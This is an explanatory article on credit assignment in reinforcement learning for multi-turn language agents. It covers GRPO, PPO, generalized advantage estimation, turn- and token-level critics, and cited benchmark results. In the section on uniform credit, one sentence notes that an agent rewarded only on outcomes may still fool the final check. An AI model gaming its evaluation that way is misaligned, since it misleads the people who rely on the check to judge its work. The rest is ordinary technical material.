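# Credit assignment across long agent trajectories

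## What does it mean to assign credit to one step among many?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action in a long sequence contributed to a result that comes only at the end. It arises throughout reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. For example, when a chess program wins after dozens of moves, the win alone doesn't show which moves helped, which made no difference, and which, if any, were blunders that the opponent failed to punish.

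Anyone who trains an AI agent now faces the same difficulty. An agent here is a language model that acts in an environment through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and reads what comes back. A turn is one complete response by the agent together with the environment's reply. A trajectory is the full sequence of turns in one attempt at a task, and it is called a rollout when the attempt is used as training data. Often the only feedback is an outcome reward, a single number given at the end, which is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed.

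In 1961, Marvin Minsky, thinking of chess and checkers programs, asked whether, if a million decisions go into winning a game, each can take a millionth of the credit. Minsky answered that this works only when the decisions hardly depend on one another, and that programs of that kind are poor problem-solvers. Richard Sutton's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), was about this problem. "Temporal" distinguishes it from the problem of deciding which parameters inside a neural network deserve the credit. Sutton's supervisor, Andrew Barto, later described the difficulty as "complex tangles of actions and their consequences". Barto said one way to deal with it is to use an adaptive critic, a component that learns to supply useful feedback immediately.

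Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) collect six later restatements of Minsky's question in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They find that the restatements agree in words, but they think credit is still poorly defined mathematically. In practice, researchers usually treat credit as the difference between two predictions of success.

### A bug fixed in five turns

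This example uses invented numbers and assumes that we can see, at every point, the chance that a coding agent will eventually fix a bug. In practice nobody can see this chance directly, and estimating it is most of the work of assigning credit.

| Turn | What the agent does | Chance before | Chance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files in the repository | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
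| 2 | Runs the failing test and finds the function at fault | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| 3 | Edits the wrong line of that function | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| 4 | Reads the new error, undoes the edit and changes the right line | 0.45 | 0.85 | +0.40 |
| 5 | Runs all the tests, repairs a leftover import and submits | 0.85 | 1 | +0.15 |

The five changes add up to 0.70, which is the distance from 0.30 to 1. They also match what a programmer reading the log would conclude: turn 4 did the most, turn 1 did nothing, and turn 3 was a mistake. (Part of any such change may be owed to the environment's reply and not to the agent's choice.)

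Training on the outcome alone gives very different figures. It subtracts the agent's average reward on this task, 0.30, from the final reward of 1 and credits every turn with the full difference, +0.70, so the five turns together receive 3.50. Listing the files gets as much credit as the repair. The bad edit also gets +0.70, which will make the agent slightly more likely to repeat it. Other attempts, in which a similar edit led to failure, have the opposite effect, and the resulting noise is the main complaint against uniform credit.

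### States, policies and values

Pignatelli and colleagues set out the standard definitions. A state, s, is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. For the coding agent, that includes the contents of every file, the installed packages and the conversation so far. The agent never sees the full state, only what its commands have printed. This is called partial observation. The agent therefore has to choose its actions based on its history, which is the running record of its own actions and the replies to them.

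A policy, π, is a rule that assigns a probability, π(a | s), to each possible action a in each state s. When the agent observes only part of the state, the history takes the place of s. For a language agent, the policy is the model.

The return from turn t is the sum of the rewards from there on, each multiplied by a power of a discount γ between 0 and 1:

Zₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

A discount factor γ below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at turn 100 is worth about 0.37 at turn 1. The five-turn example uses γ = 1, so its rewards are not discounted.

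Three further quantities follow, where E stands for the average over everything that might happen next:

V(s) = E[Zₜ | sₜ = s], the value of a state

Q(s, a) = E[Zₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a], the action value

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage

The value of a state is the expected return if the agent continues with its current policy. When the only reward is a 1 for success and γ is 1, the value is the probability of success, which the table lists. The action value is the expected return if the agent takes a given action first and then follows the policy. The advantage is the action value minus the state value, and it measures how much better an action is than what the agent would do on average in the same state. The value before turn 3 was 0.60, so if the bad edit always leads to a state with value 0.45, its advantage is −0.15.

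All of these depend on the policy, so credit does too. Turn 3 has a credit of −0.15 because the current agent sometimes fails to recover from a bad edit. Once it learns to notice and undo every such edit, the same edit in the same file will have a credit of almost zero.

### From credit to a change in the model

Credit matters because it scales the updates to the model. Policy gradient methods improve a policy by estimating the direction in which to move its parameters so that the expected return, J, rises. The basic formula is

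∇J = E[ Σₜ Ψₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The term ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more probable. The factor Ψₜ in front of it is the credit. A positive value makes the action more likely, a negative value makes it less likely, and the magnitude sets the strength of the change. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists six quantities that can serve as Ψₜ, including the total reward of the trajectory, the reward that follows the action, and the advantage. With exact values, all six give the same gradient on average. They differ in variance, which is how widely the estimates from individual batches of attempts scatter around that average, and the advantage gives nearly the lowest variance possible. Much of the work on credit assignment for language agents tries to find a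 better Ψₜ that is still practical to compute.

The freedom to choose comes largely from one fact about baselines. Subtract from the credit any number b(s) that depends only on what happened before the action, and the expected gradient stays as it was. The proof takes one line:

Σₐ π(a | s) b(s) ∇log π(a | s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity π∇log π = ∇π. The next uses the fact that the probabilities of all actions sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. A policy cannot make every action more likely at once, so credit that pushes all of them up equally cancels out. The baseline does change the variance of the gradient estimate. Without a baseline, an agent that receives 1 for success and 0 for failure learns nothing from its failures. With a baseline of 0.30, a success counts as +0.70 and a failure as −0.30.

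### Comparing whole attempts

PPO (proximal policy optimization), for years the usual algorithm for fine-tuning language models by reinforcement learning, gets its baseline from a critic, a second model trained to predict value at every token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a language model for mathematics, describes two problems with the critic. It is typically about as large as the model being fine-tuned, which adds to the memory and computation needed. It is also hard to make accurate at every token, because usually only the last token receives a reward.

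Its replacement was GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The method samples a group of answers to the same question, scores each one, and takes the group's own average as the baseline:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The hat marks an estimate, and every token of answer i receives the same Âᵢ. If the coding agent makes ten attempts at its bug and three succeed, the average reward is 0.30 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each success receives 0.70 / 0.46, or roughly 1.5, and each failure roughly −0.65. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, omits the division, so each success receives the plain +0.70 of the five-turn example. The baseline argument applies to the subtraction but not to the division, which gives extra weight to tasks that the agent nearly always passes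 or nearly always fails. Strictly, the subtraction also shrinks the expected gradient by a small constant factor, because the average includes the attempt's own reward.

The formula is now used well beyond its original setting. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which studies mathematical reasoning with tool calls, starts from the same advantage, a single number for each whole trajectory.

### Learning from a change in prediction

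GRPO assigns credit only after an attempt ends. Temporal-difference learning, a much older idea, uses changes in predictions along the way. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gives the example of a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. The forecast is 50 per cent on Monday and 75 per cent on Tuesday. The conventional method compares every forecast with Saturday's actual weather. A temporal-difference method compares Monday's forecast with Tuesday's, so it can raise the prediction for days like Monday before Saturday arrives. Sutton identified the best-known early case as Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which corrected its evaluation of each position using its evaluation of the next.

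For an agent the quantity of interest is the temporal-difference error, the immediate reward plus the change in predicted value across one turn:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The last column of the five-turn table lists these errors. At turn 5 the attempt ends with a reward of 1 and no further value remains, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0.85 = 0.15. The errors sum to 0.70 because the intermediate values cancel in pairs. If V is correct, the average of δₜ over the environment's possible replies equals the advantage of the action, which is why a change in value can be used to measure credit.

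If V is wrong, it cannot. Schulman and colleagues built generalized advantage estimation to manage that risk. Their estimator adds to each turn's error a fading share of the errors that come later, with a setting λ between 0 and 1 that controls how fast the share fades:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0 only the turn's own error counts. At λ = 1 the sum collapses to the actual return minus V(sₜ), and later predictions drop out altogether. Applied to the five turns, with γ = 1, the formula gives:

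| Turn | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.17 | +0.70 | +0.70 |
| 2 | +0.30 | +0.34 | +0.70 | +0.70 |
| 3 | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| 4 | +0.40 | +0.48 | +0.55 | +0.70 |
| 5 | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.70 |

At turn 3, the bad edit receives negative credit only when λ is below one third. Above that, the later recovery outweighs it. With λ = 1, the edit receives +0.40 in this attempt, but the estimate is correct on average. From the state after the edit, 45 per cent of attempts succeed and give the edit 1 − 0.60 = +0.40, while 55 per cent fail and give it −0.60. The mean is −0.15, the true advantage, but the variance between attempts means that it takes many of them to show this. Setting λ to 0 gives −0.15 from a single attempt if the critic's predictions are right. If a critic instead rates the state after the edit at 0.75, perhaps because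 the new code looks plausible, the edit receives +0.15 every time, and more attempts will not remove the error unless the critic changes. Schulman and colleagues consider this kind of error, called bias, worse than variance because a biased method can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data.

They treat the discount γ as a similar compromise. A discount below 1 in effect ignores consequences much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps away, however good the critic is. At γ = 0.99 that is about 100 steps, which is tolerable for an agent if each step is a turn but far too short if each step is a token.

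### Turns and tokens

Each action a language agent takes is itself a long sequence of tokens. At turn 4, the coding agent might write several hundred tokens of reasoning and then a one-line edit. Zhang therefore splits credit assignment into two questions, which turn was critical and which tokens within it mattered. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and a turn's credit of +0.40 passes unchanged to each one. The token that names the right line gets the same credit as those in the polite sentence before it, so even perfect credit assignment across turns would not show which tokens mattered.

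The levels also differ in how the next state is determined. Within a response, the next state is the old text plus one new token. Between turns, it also includes the environment's output, which may depend on things the agent cannot see, such as the state of a server or a file it never opened.

Length makes both questions harder. When *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, training capped each answer at 1,024 tokens, and the model did not interact with an environment. Zhang puts answers from later reasoning models at about 500 tokens for school mathematics and more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Agents became a major target of such training from 2024 onwards, and Zhang's survey puts their trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns and commonly 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. The survey's one concrete case, agents averaging about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens on the software-repair benchmark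 SWE-bench, is taken from another paper. Even at 100,000 tokens, GRPO applies a single number to about a hundred times as many tokens as the longest answer allowed in its first training run.

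## What goes wrong when every step gets the same credit?

A single number for a whole attempt looks too crude to teach anything about one turn, yet on average it gives the right gradient. Take the bad edit at turn 3 of the bug-fixing example, which received +0.70 in an attempt that went on to succeed. With R for the final reward and b for the agent's average reward on the task, that figure is a sum of three parts:

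R − b = [V(s₃) − b] + A(s₃, a₃) + [R − Q(s₃, a₃)]

0.70 = 0.30 − 0.15 + 0.55

The 0.30 is the agent's gain before the edit, when its chance of success was 0.60 against an average of 0.30. The −0.15 is the advantage of the edit itself. The 0.55 came afterwards, when the agent turned a 0.45 chance into a success by recovering well or by having some luck with the environment. Only the −0.15 remains in the expected gradient, because the 0.30 was settled before the action and drops out as a baseline does, and the later part averages zero over all attempts that reach this point.

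*RTPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for agents, describes the same mixture and warns that the parts from before and after a turn can reverse the direction of an update. This can happen to an update from a limited batch, but not to the average update. The paper also points out that other attempts are a poor basis for comparison mid-task, since one may be issuing a search query while another is running code.

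### How many attempts it takes

How long the averaging takes depends on how much a turn matters. Suppose an agent succeeds about half the time, and at one turn it can either read an error log or skip it. Reading the log adds five percentage points to its chance of success. After n attempts with each choice, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

√(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n)

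For a difference of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, n must be 0.5 × (2/0.05)² = 800, or 1,600 attempts in all. Even then, a real five-point difference would reach two standard errors only about half the time, because the estimate is about as likely to fall below the true value as above it. Detecting a one-point difference by the same standard takes 25 times as many attempts.

*The Critical Horizon* (2026) formalizes the general point that when the learner sees only outcomes, any test of whether a step was correct must rely on the difference the step makes to outcomes. If that difference is small, the test needs a lot of data.

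### Does the noise grow with the number of turns?

That calculation gives 800 whether an attempt has five turns or five hundred, provided that success stays near 50 per cent. Length still matters because every turn adjusts the same model, so noise from every turn affects the same parameters.

Write uₜ for one component of ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ), the direction that makes turn t's action more probable. For an attempt of T turns, uniform credit multiplies the sum of these by one number, A:

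g = A(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T)

By the baseline identity, each uₜ averages zero whatever happened before it. The terms are therefore uncorrelated, and their mean squares add. If each has mean square σ², and if A² is unrelated to the square of the sum, then

E[g²] = E[A²] · T · σ²

The variance of g is this quantity minus the square of the average gradient, which is usually much smaller. So the variance grows roughly in proportion to T, and the standard deviation, or noise, in proportion to √T. The signal is the average of g, and only turns where the choice affects success contribute to it. If a task has 100 turns and only one affects success, the signal is no larger than in a one-turn task, but the noise is 10 times larger. Averaging over n attempts divides the noise by √n, so the agent needs 100 times as many attempts to reach the same ratio of signal to noise.

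Zhang correctly writes that no multiplier based on the horizon alone holds everywhere, but contradicts this elsewhere in the survey by putting the signal-to-noise ratio per action at roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one. In Zhang's own formula, the variance grows in proportion to T, which would make the ratio 10 times worse and increase the number of attempts needed by a factor of 100. Both figures depend on the assumptions above. An agent that nearly always does the same thing at the 99 routine turns adds little noise there, because its u's are close to zero. The signal can also grow if many turns affect the result.

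Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, replace the horizon with what they call decision density, ρ, the fraction of turns at which the choice affects the result. For a coding agent, the choice matters when it decides whether the bug is in the parser or the optimizer, but usually not when it runs the whole test suite instead of the one failing test. They prove that perfect turn-level credit has a better signal-to-noise ratio than uniform credit, by a factor proportional to 1/√ρ. With five decisive turns in 100, that factor is about 4.5 times some constant.

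Their proof assumes that the decisive part of the task stays fixed as the number of routine turns grows. It also requires that attempts in a group don't all earn the same reward, and that the agent keeps varying its behaviour on routine turns, which it may stop doing late in training. The advantage of turn-level credit shrinks when either of these requirements fails, or when the critic's errors are large compared with ρ. In an artificial environment where they could set ρ exactly, the formula explained 99.9 per cent of the variation in the measured ratio. But the environment was built to satisfy the assumptions, so this result confirms the algebra and doesn't show how low ρ is for real agents.

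### Good turns in bad attempts

In a small batch, the noise can punish useful steps and reward unnecessary ones. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes this for agents that search the web. If a failed attempt begins with searches that bring the answer closer, uniform credit punishes them as heavily as the mistake that caused the failure. It also rewards any redundant searches in a successful attempt.

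Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Credit* that attempts at the same question tend to resemble one another, so a similar search often appears in both successes and failures. If the identical opening search appears in all eight attempts of a GRPO group, its credits add up to zero, which is correct because the agent had no alternative to compare it with. But suppose four of the eight attempts succeed, so that each success receives +1 and each failure −1, and a useful search appears in only three attempts. If two of those three fail for unrelated reasons, the search receives a net credit of −1 in that update. Other batches will eventually correct this, and measuring single turns after training can show how much of the error remains.

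### Groups that teach nothing

If every attempt in a GRPO group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero. An agent with a 1 per cent success rate fails all eight attempts in a group with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92 per cent. The table shows the share of groups in which every attempt earns the same reward, assuming independent attempts and a reward of 0 or 1.

| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 |
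|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none |

If an agent solves a task 99 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of groups of eight attempts succeed entirely, the same share that fail entirely when the success rate is 1 per cent. Larger groups help, but at a 1 per cent success rate a group needs 69 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success, and each attempt may run to a hundred turns.

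When all the attempts in a group have the same outcome and the group average is the only baseline, dividing the outcome more finely among the turns doesn't help. Distinguishing one failure from another requires other information. In *TRACE*, for example, the outcome part of the credit is zero in such a group, so the agent can learn only from separate rewards for individual turns.

### The echo trap

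Training can also make agents worse. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on four tasks: Bandit, a single choice between two options with uncertain payoffs; Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; Frozen Lake, a walk across a slippery grid; and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Attempts lasted at most five turns. The agents improved quickly on WebShop, but on Bandit and Sokoban their performance improved and then collapsed. In Bandit, their reasoning was varied at first, but they came to repeat the same few phrases, a pattern Wang and colleagues named the "echo trap".

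The spread of rewards within groups often fell before performance did. In one Frozen Lake run, it dropped sharply at training step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. This pattern motivated training only on the tasks where rewards varied most. In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the most variable 75 per cent of tasks delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50 per cent prevented it.

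Zhang attributes the echo trap to uniform credit, arguing that its gradient is too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones. The experiments don't support this as the full explanation. The collapse occurred even in Bandit, where there is only one turn to credit, and under PPO, whose critic gives each token its own advantage. PPO lasted longer than GRPO in Bandit and Sokoban, which suggests that finer credit helps, but GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, where random slips make values hard to predict.

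In a follow-up, *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) point to a different cause. They found that an agent's reasoning can stay varied on any one task while no longer depending on which task it is, a problem they call template collapse. Entropy, the usual measure of variety, doesn't detect this. They instead check whether the model assigns a piece of the agent's reasoning the highest probability under the prompt that produced it or under another prompt in the batch.

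Their explanation involves regularization, the extra terms in training that keep a model close to its starting point and its output varied. They sorted tasks by how much the rewards varied within a group. As this variation decreased, the gradient from the rewards shrank, but the gradient from regularization stayed the same. A group whose rewards are all the same therefore still changes the model, but in a direction unrelated to the task.

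Filtering out such groups raised the best Sokoban score of a 3-billion-parameter model under PPO from 12.9 to 28.9 per cent, though it lowered the Frozen Lake score under GRPO from 70.9 to 67.9. A more direct test used separate models trained on four bands of Sokoban tasks. The model trained on the band with the most reward variation reached 21.1 per cent success, and those trained on the two bands with the least reached about 11. The benefit of filtering disappeared in an almost entirely random version of Frozen Lake, because rewards there varied mostly by luck. Together, the two studies link collapse more closely to a lack of reward differences between attempts than to shared credit within an attempt.

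### The case for uniform credit

Uniform credit needs no critic, judge or labels for individual steps. Apart from the error caused by GRPO's built-in scaling, its errors are noise, which more data will reduce. It rewards only the final result, so an agent can't get more reward by merely appearing to make progress, although it may still fool the final check. Pernot and Retault find that when most turns matter, uniform credit can compete with turn-level credit without the overhead of a critic.

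There is also a theoretical argument that outcomes contain more information than they seem to. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare outcome supervision, in which the learner sees only the total reward of each trajectory, with process supervision, in which it sees the reward of every step. Their learner takes n recorded trajectories of H steps and fits a reward function for single steps, choosing the one whose sums best match the recorded totals. If J(π) is the true expected reward of a policy π and Ĵ(π) is its expected reward under the fitted function, then with probability at least 1 − δ

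|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C log(M/δ) / n)

M is the number of reward functions under consideration. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, of how often π reaches a given state and action to how often the policy that produced the data did.

Surprisingly, C concerns single steps rather than whole trajectories. Suppose the recorded policy chose evenly between two actions at each of 20 steps, and π always takes the first. If the state doesn't record past choices, C is 2, while the corresponding ratio for whole trajectories is 2²⁰, about a million. The smaller ratio is enough because the proof rules out errors that cancel across steps in the recorded totals and reappear under a new policy. It relies on the Markov property, which means that, given the present state, the future doesn't depend on how the agent got there. So if the errors before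 a frequently visited state varied much, later errors could not consistently cancel them, and the variation would appear in the totals.

Any method that needs step rewards can then use the fitted ones. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in H, which may be large. Solving the bound for n gives H³, which is a million at 100 steps, but this is an upper limit and the n actually needed may be far lower.

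The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the data cover what the new policy will do. For language agents, coverage is the assumption more likely to fail. Their state usually includes the whole history, so each final state belongs to a single trajectory, and C in the example rises from 2 to a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for models that treat each token as an action. Process supervision also has a narrow meaning here: seeing the true reward of each step. In a task that gives a reward only at the end, those rewards are zero until the last step, so seeing them adds nothing.

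Most importantly, the theorem applies to a learner that works out rewards for individual steps, so it supports using outcome data but not giving every turn the same credit. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

They also leave out exploration, since their main theorem assumes that the data already exists. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that collects its own data. It proves that the learner can learn efficiently from outcomes if one fixed mixture of data could cover every policy it might try. But it also presents a two-step task in which, with outcome rewards, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with d, the number of dimensions of the reward function. With a reward at each step, the number grows only as d².

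## Can a learned value function tell which turn mattered?

A critic can assign credit to individual turns without turn-level labels. It predicts the final reward from the attempt so far, and a turn gets credit if the prediction is higher after it than before. The correct prediction at an intermediate turn is unknown, so the training target has to come from another source.

The simplest target is the final reward, R. After each attempt, the trainer adjusts the critic to reduce its squared error at every turn:

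loss = (V(sₜ) − R)²

In the bug-fixing example, the target for the state after the bad edit is 1 in attempts that recover and 0 in attempts that don't. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of those targets, 0.45, which is the true value. Estimating it accurately takes many attempts, since each one provides only a 1 or a 0.

Bootstrapping, as in temporal-difference learning, replaces the final reward with the critic's own prediction one turn later:

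loss = (V(sₜ) − [rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁)])²

In the successful attempt, the target for the state after the bad edit is now 0.85. Targets like this vary less than final rewards of 1 or 0, but an error in the later prediction passes to the earlier one. Information about the reward also moves back only about one turn per round of updates, which is slow over a hundred turns. The λ parameter from generalized advantage estimation can blend the two targets. Setting it to 1 uses the final reward, and setting it to 0 uses the next prediction.

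### One wrong prediction

Take again the critic that rates the state after the bad edit at 0.75 instead of 0.45, with every other prediction right.

| Turn | Accurate critic, λ = 0 | Wrong critic, λ = 0 | Accurate critic, λ = 1 | Wrong critic, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.70 | +0.70 |
| 2 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.70 | +0.70 |
| 3 | −0.15 | +0.15 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| 4 | +0.40 | +0.10 | +0.55 | +0.25 |
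| 5 | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

At λ = 0, the error moves 0.30 of credit from the repair at turn 4 to the mistake at turn 3. The total is still 0.70, so the error can't be detected from the sum.

At λ = 1, only turn 4 changes. The trainer subtracts 0.75 whatever the agent does from that state, so the prediction acts as a baseline and its error cancels on average. At λ = 0, the trainer treats the wrong prediction as the result of the action at turn 3. A critic can therefore separate the turns of a single attempt sharply only when λ is well below 1, where its errors can also train the agent toward the wrong behavior.

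### From tokens to turns

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette et al., 2024), an early design for language agents, used a critic that evaluates whole turns and left the choice of words to a separate token-level method. Token-level critics were very slow at the time, and one took more than ten days to converge on a task where imitating successful attempts took less than a day.

ArCHer trains two turn-level models. One predicts Q, the value of giving a particular response in a particular state, and the other predicts V, the value of the state itself. The Q model bootstraps from a delayed copy of the V model, so its target doesn't shift with every update. To train the V model, the current agent writes new responses to stored states, and the model learns to match their average Q. These responses don't have to be sent to the environment.

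This arrangement allows a replay buffer, a store of all past interactions that training can reuse. A stored turn still records what the action led to, even if the agent has since changed, and V supplies the average over what the current agent would do. PPO soon has to discard its data because it learns from attempts by the current or a very recent version of the agent.

The token-level policy then treats each response as a separate task. It receives Q − V as a reward at the end of the response and learns by an ordinary policy gradient. Zhou and colleagues report about 100 times the sample efficiency of methods such as PPO, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. This efficiency is measured in interactions with the environment and excludes the computation for the two extra models.

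In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the turn-level idea to PPO. They argue that a token-level critic struggles because the state grows by one token within a response but by a whole block of tool output between turns. Turn-PPO's critic predicts value once per turn, just before the agent responds, and every token in the response gets the same advantage.

Counting in turns also makes it easier to set λ below 1, because the weighting from λ, like that from the discount γ, fades much too fast when each step is a token. Li and colleagues used a λ of 0.9 per turn and found that token-level PPO needed a λ of exactly 1. But a token-level λ below 1 can work if it is close enough to 1. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) found that 0.999888 beat 1 on reasoning tasks with responses of up to 8,192 tokens.

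Li and colleagues report these average rewards:

| Task and model | GRPO | PPO, token-level critic | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, no long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, long reasoning | collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

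Turn-PPO's gains over token-level PPO on WebShop are small and have no error bars. Its gains on Sokoban are larger, but better credit assignment may not explain all of them. PPO stops an update once the probability of an action has moved too far. Turn-PPO applies this limit to whole responses, which blocks many more updates and may account for some of the added stability.

### Credit for turns and tokens together

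A turn-level critic still gives every token in a response the same credit. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train one critic with two outputs, a value for the turn and a value before each token. They then combine the two advantages:

credit of a token = turn advantage + α × (token advantage − mean token advantage in that response)

Suppose the repair at turn 4 has a turn advantage of 0.40, and its response has three tokens, with token advantages of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. Their mean is 0.3, so with α = 1 the tokens receive 0.20, 0.20 and 0.80. The average is still 0.40 because the token-level estimate only redistributes the credit set by the turn-level estimate.

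With Qwen2.5-1.5B, VETTA succeeded on 91.9 per cent of ALFWorld's text-based household chores and 73.8 per cent of WebShop tasks. The best competing method, which compares actions taken in repeated states and has no critic, reached 86.1 and 67.4 per cent. The margins shrank to about one point with a 7-billion-parameter model. In a visual version of Sokoban with a reward only for success, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 84.9 per cent with VETTA, 78.1 with Turn-PPO and 35.4 with a token-level critic.

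On WebShop, combining turn and token credit helped only with the mean subtracted. The centred combination reached 72.8 per cent, while the plain sum reached only 55.0, below turn credit alone (59.8) and token credit alone (67.4). In their main comparisons, Chen and colleagues repeated the evaluation with three random seeds but not the training, so the error bars don't cover differences between training runs. They also chose different values of α for different benchmarks.

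Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, arrive at the same centred formula with a single set of token-level predictions. If you add up the temporal-difference errors of all the tokens in a response, the predictions in the middle cancel:

turn error = reward, if any + V(start of next turn) − V(start of this turn)

So the turn's credit depends only on predictions at turn boundaries, however long the response is. Ren and colleagues examined a critic's predictions over 2,048 attempts by a search agent. In the median attempt, differences between turns accounted for 89.5 per cent of the variation in those predictions. This suggests that turns are the natural unit for assigning credit, although the critic's predictions may differ from the true values.

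Their training results complicate the picture. On BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, they trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters:

| Method | Success on one attempt |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.3% |
| PPO, token-level critic | 40.9% |
| Multiscale method, turn credit only | 41.8% |
| Full multiscale method | 48.1% |

Turn-level credit alone barely improved on PPO. Most of the gain came from redistributing credit within each response, where the critic's predictions varied least. The full method also weights each update by how much the probability of the whole response has changed. Replacing that weight with a separate weight for each token lowered the score to 45.7. Ren and colleagues trained each setting once and selected the best checkpoint from each run, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

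### Why critics fail on long tasks

A critic usually starts as a copy of a language model with a new, randomly initialized output layer, so the agent initially learns from predictions that are noise. The targets are also sparse, because a hundred-turn attempt gives the critic a hundred training examples that all carry the same final reward. The correct values also change with the policy, so the critic needs further training each time the agent improves.

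Researchers usually measure a critic's accuracy by explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (variance of R − V) / (variance of R)

Perfect predictions score 1, and a constant prediction scores 0. Below 0, subtracting the critic's predictions adds noise to the credit.

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report how bad a cold start can be. They trained an agent with 122 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active for any one token, to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal, using a critic of the same size. In their first run, the critic started untrained and its explained variance began at −33.6, so its errors had almost 35 times the variance of the rewards. Explained variance was negative at 30 of the 58 logged steps.

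For the main run, they warmed up the critic by training it alongside an agent for one pass through about 14,600 tasks, then discarding the agent. They calibrated the critic on the new agent's attempts for two further rounds before training began. The critic's explained variance never went below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. The two runs used different tasks and rewards, so the warm-up may not account for the whole difference.

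High explained variance also doesn't show that a critic can tell turns apart. The measure pools attempts at different tasks, so a critic can score well by recognizing which tasks are easy. In T1's main run, the reward was the number of tests passed divided by 20, and the number of tests per task varied, with a median of 4 and a maximum of about 35. A critic that had learned only which kinds of task have many tests would explain a good deal of the variance. In earlier experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues raised the critic's learning rate, and explained variance turned positive at step 30 instead of step 50, but the agent's reward didn't improve.

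Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested whether an ordinary PPO critic can rank alternative actions correctly, which is the ability that matters for credit. On ALFWorld and WebShop, they paused attempts at various points, sampled alternative next actions and ran each one to the end several times to estimate its value. They then checked whether the critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as these estimates. Its ranking got worse with distance from the end of the task and was close to chance for the most distant third of states. It also fluctuated during training. This is the most direct evidence here on whether a critic can tell which turn mattered, and it shows that the ordinary critic mostly couldn't do so for early turns.

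### What T1 does and doesn't compare

T1's reward gives partial credit for tests passed, and Yang and colleagues call it dense. It is still a single number given at the end of the attempt, and the critic has to spread it over the turns. Training uses λ = 1, so each token's credit is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point.

The agent's score rose from 49.4 to 64.0 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. In the earlier run, which rewarded only complete success, the score rose from 43.8 to 47.2 per cent. The later run used a denser reward, but the runs also differed in their tasks, starting models, critics and a technique for keeping training consistent with generation. Yang and colleagues say they haven't isolated the effect of the reward.

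Their comparison of critics with GRPO is better matched, since both runs used the same tasks and partial-credit reward. GRPO scored 51.7 per cent at steps 10 and 20, while PPO with the warmed-up critic scored 56.2 per cent at step 10. The gap is four tasks out of 89, and repeated evaluations of a single checkpoint can differ by about three. PPO also had the advantage of a critic trained in an earlier run.

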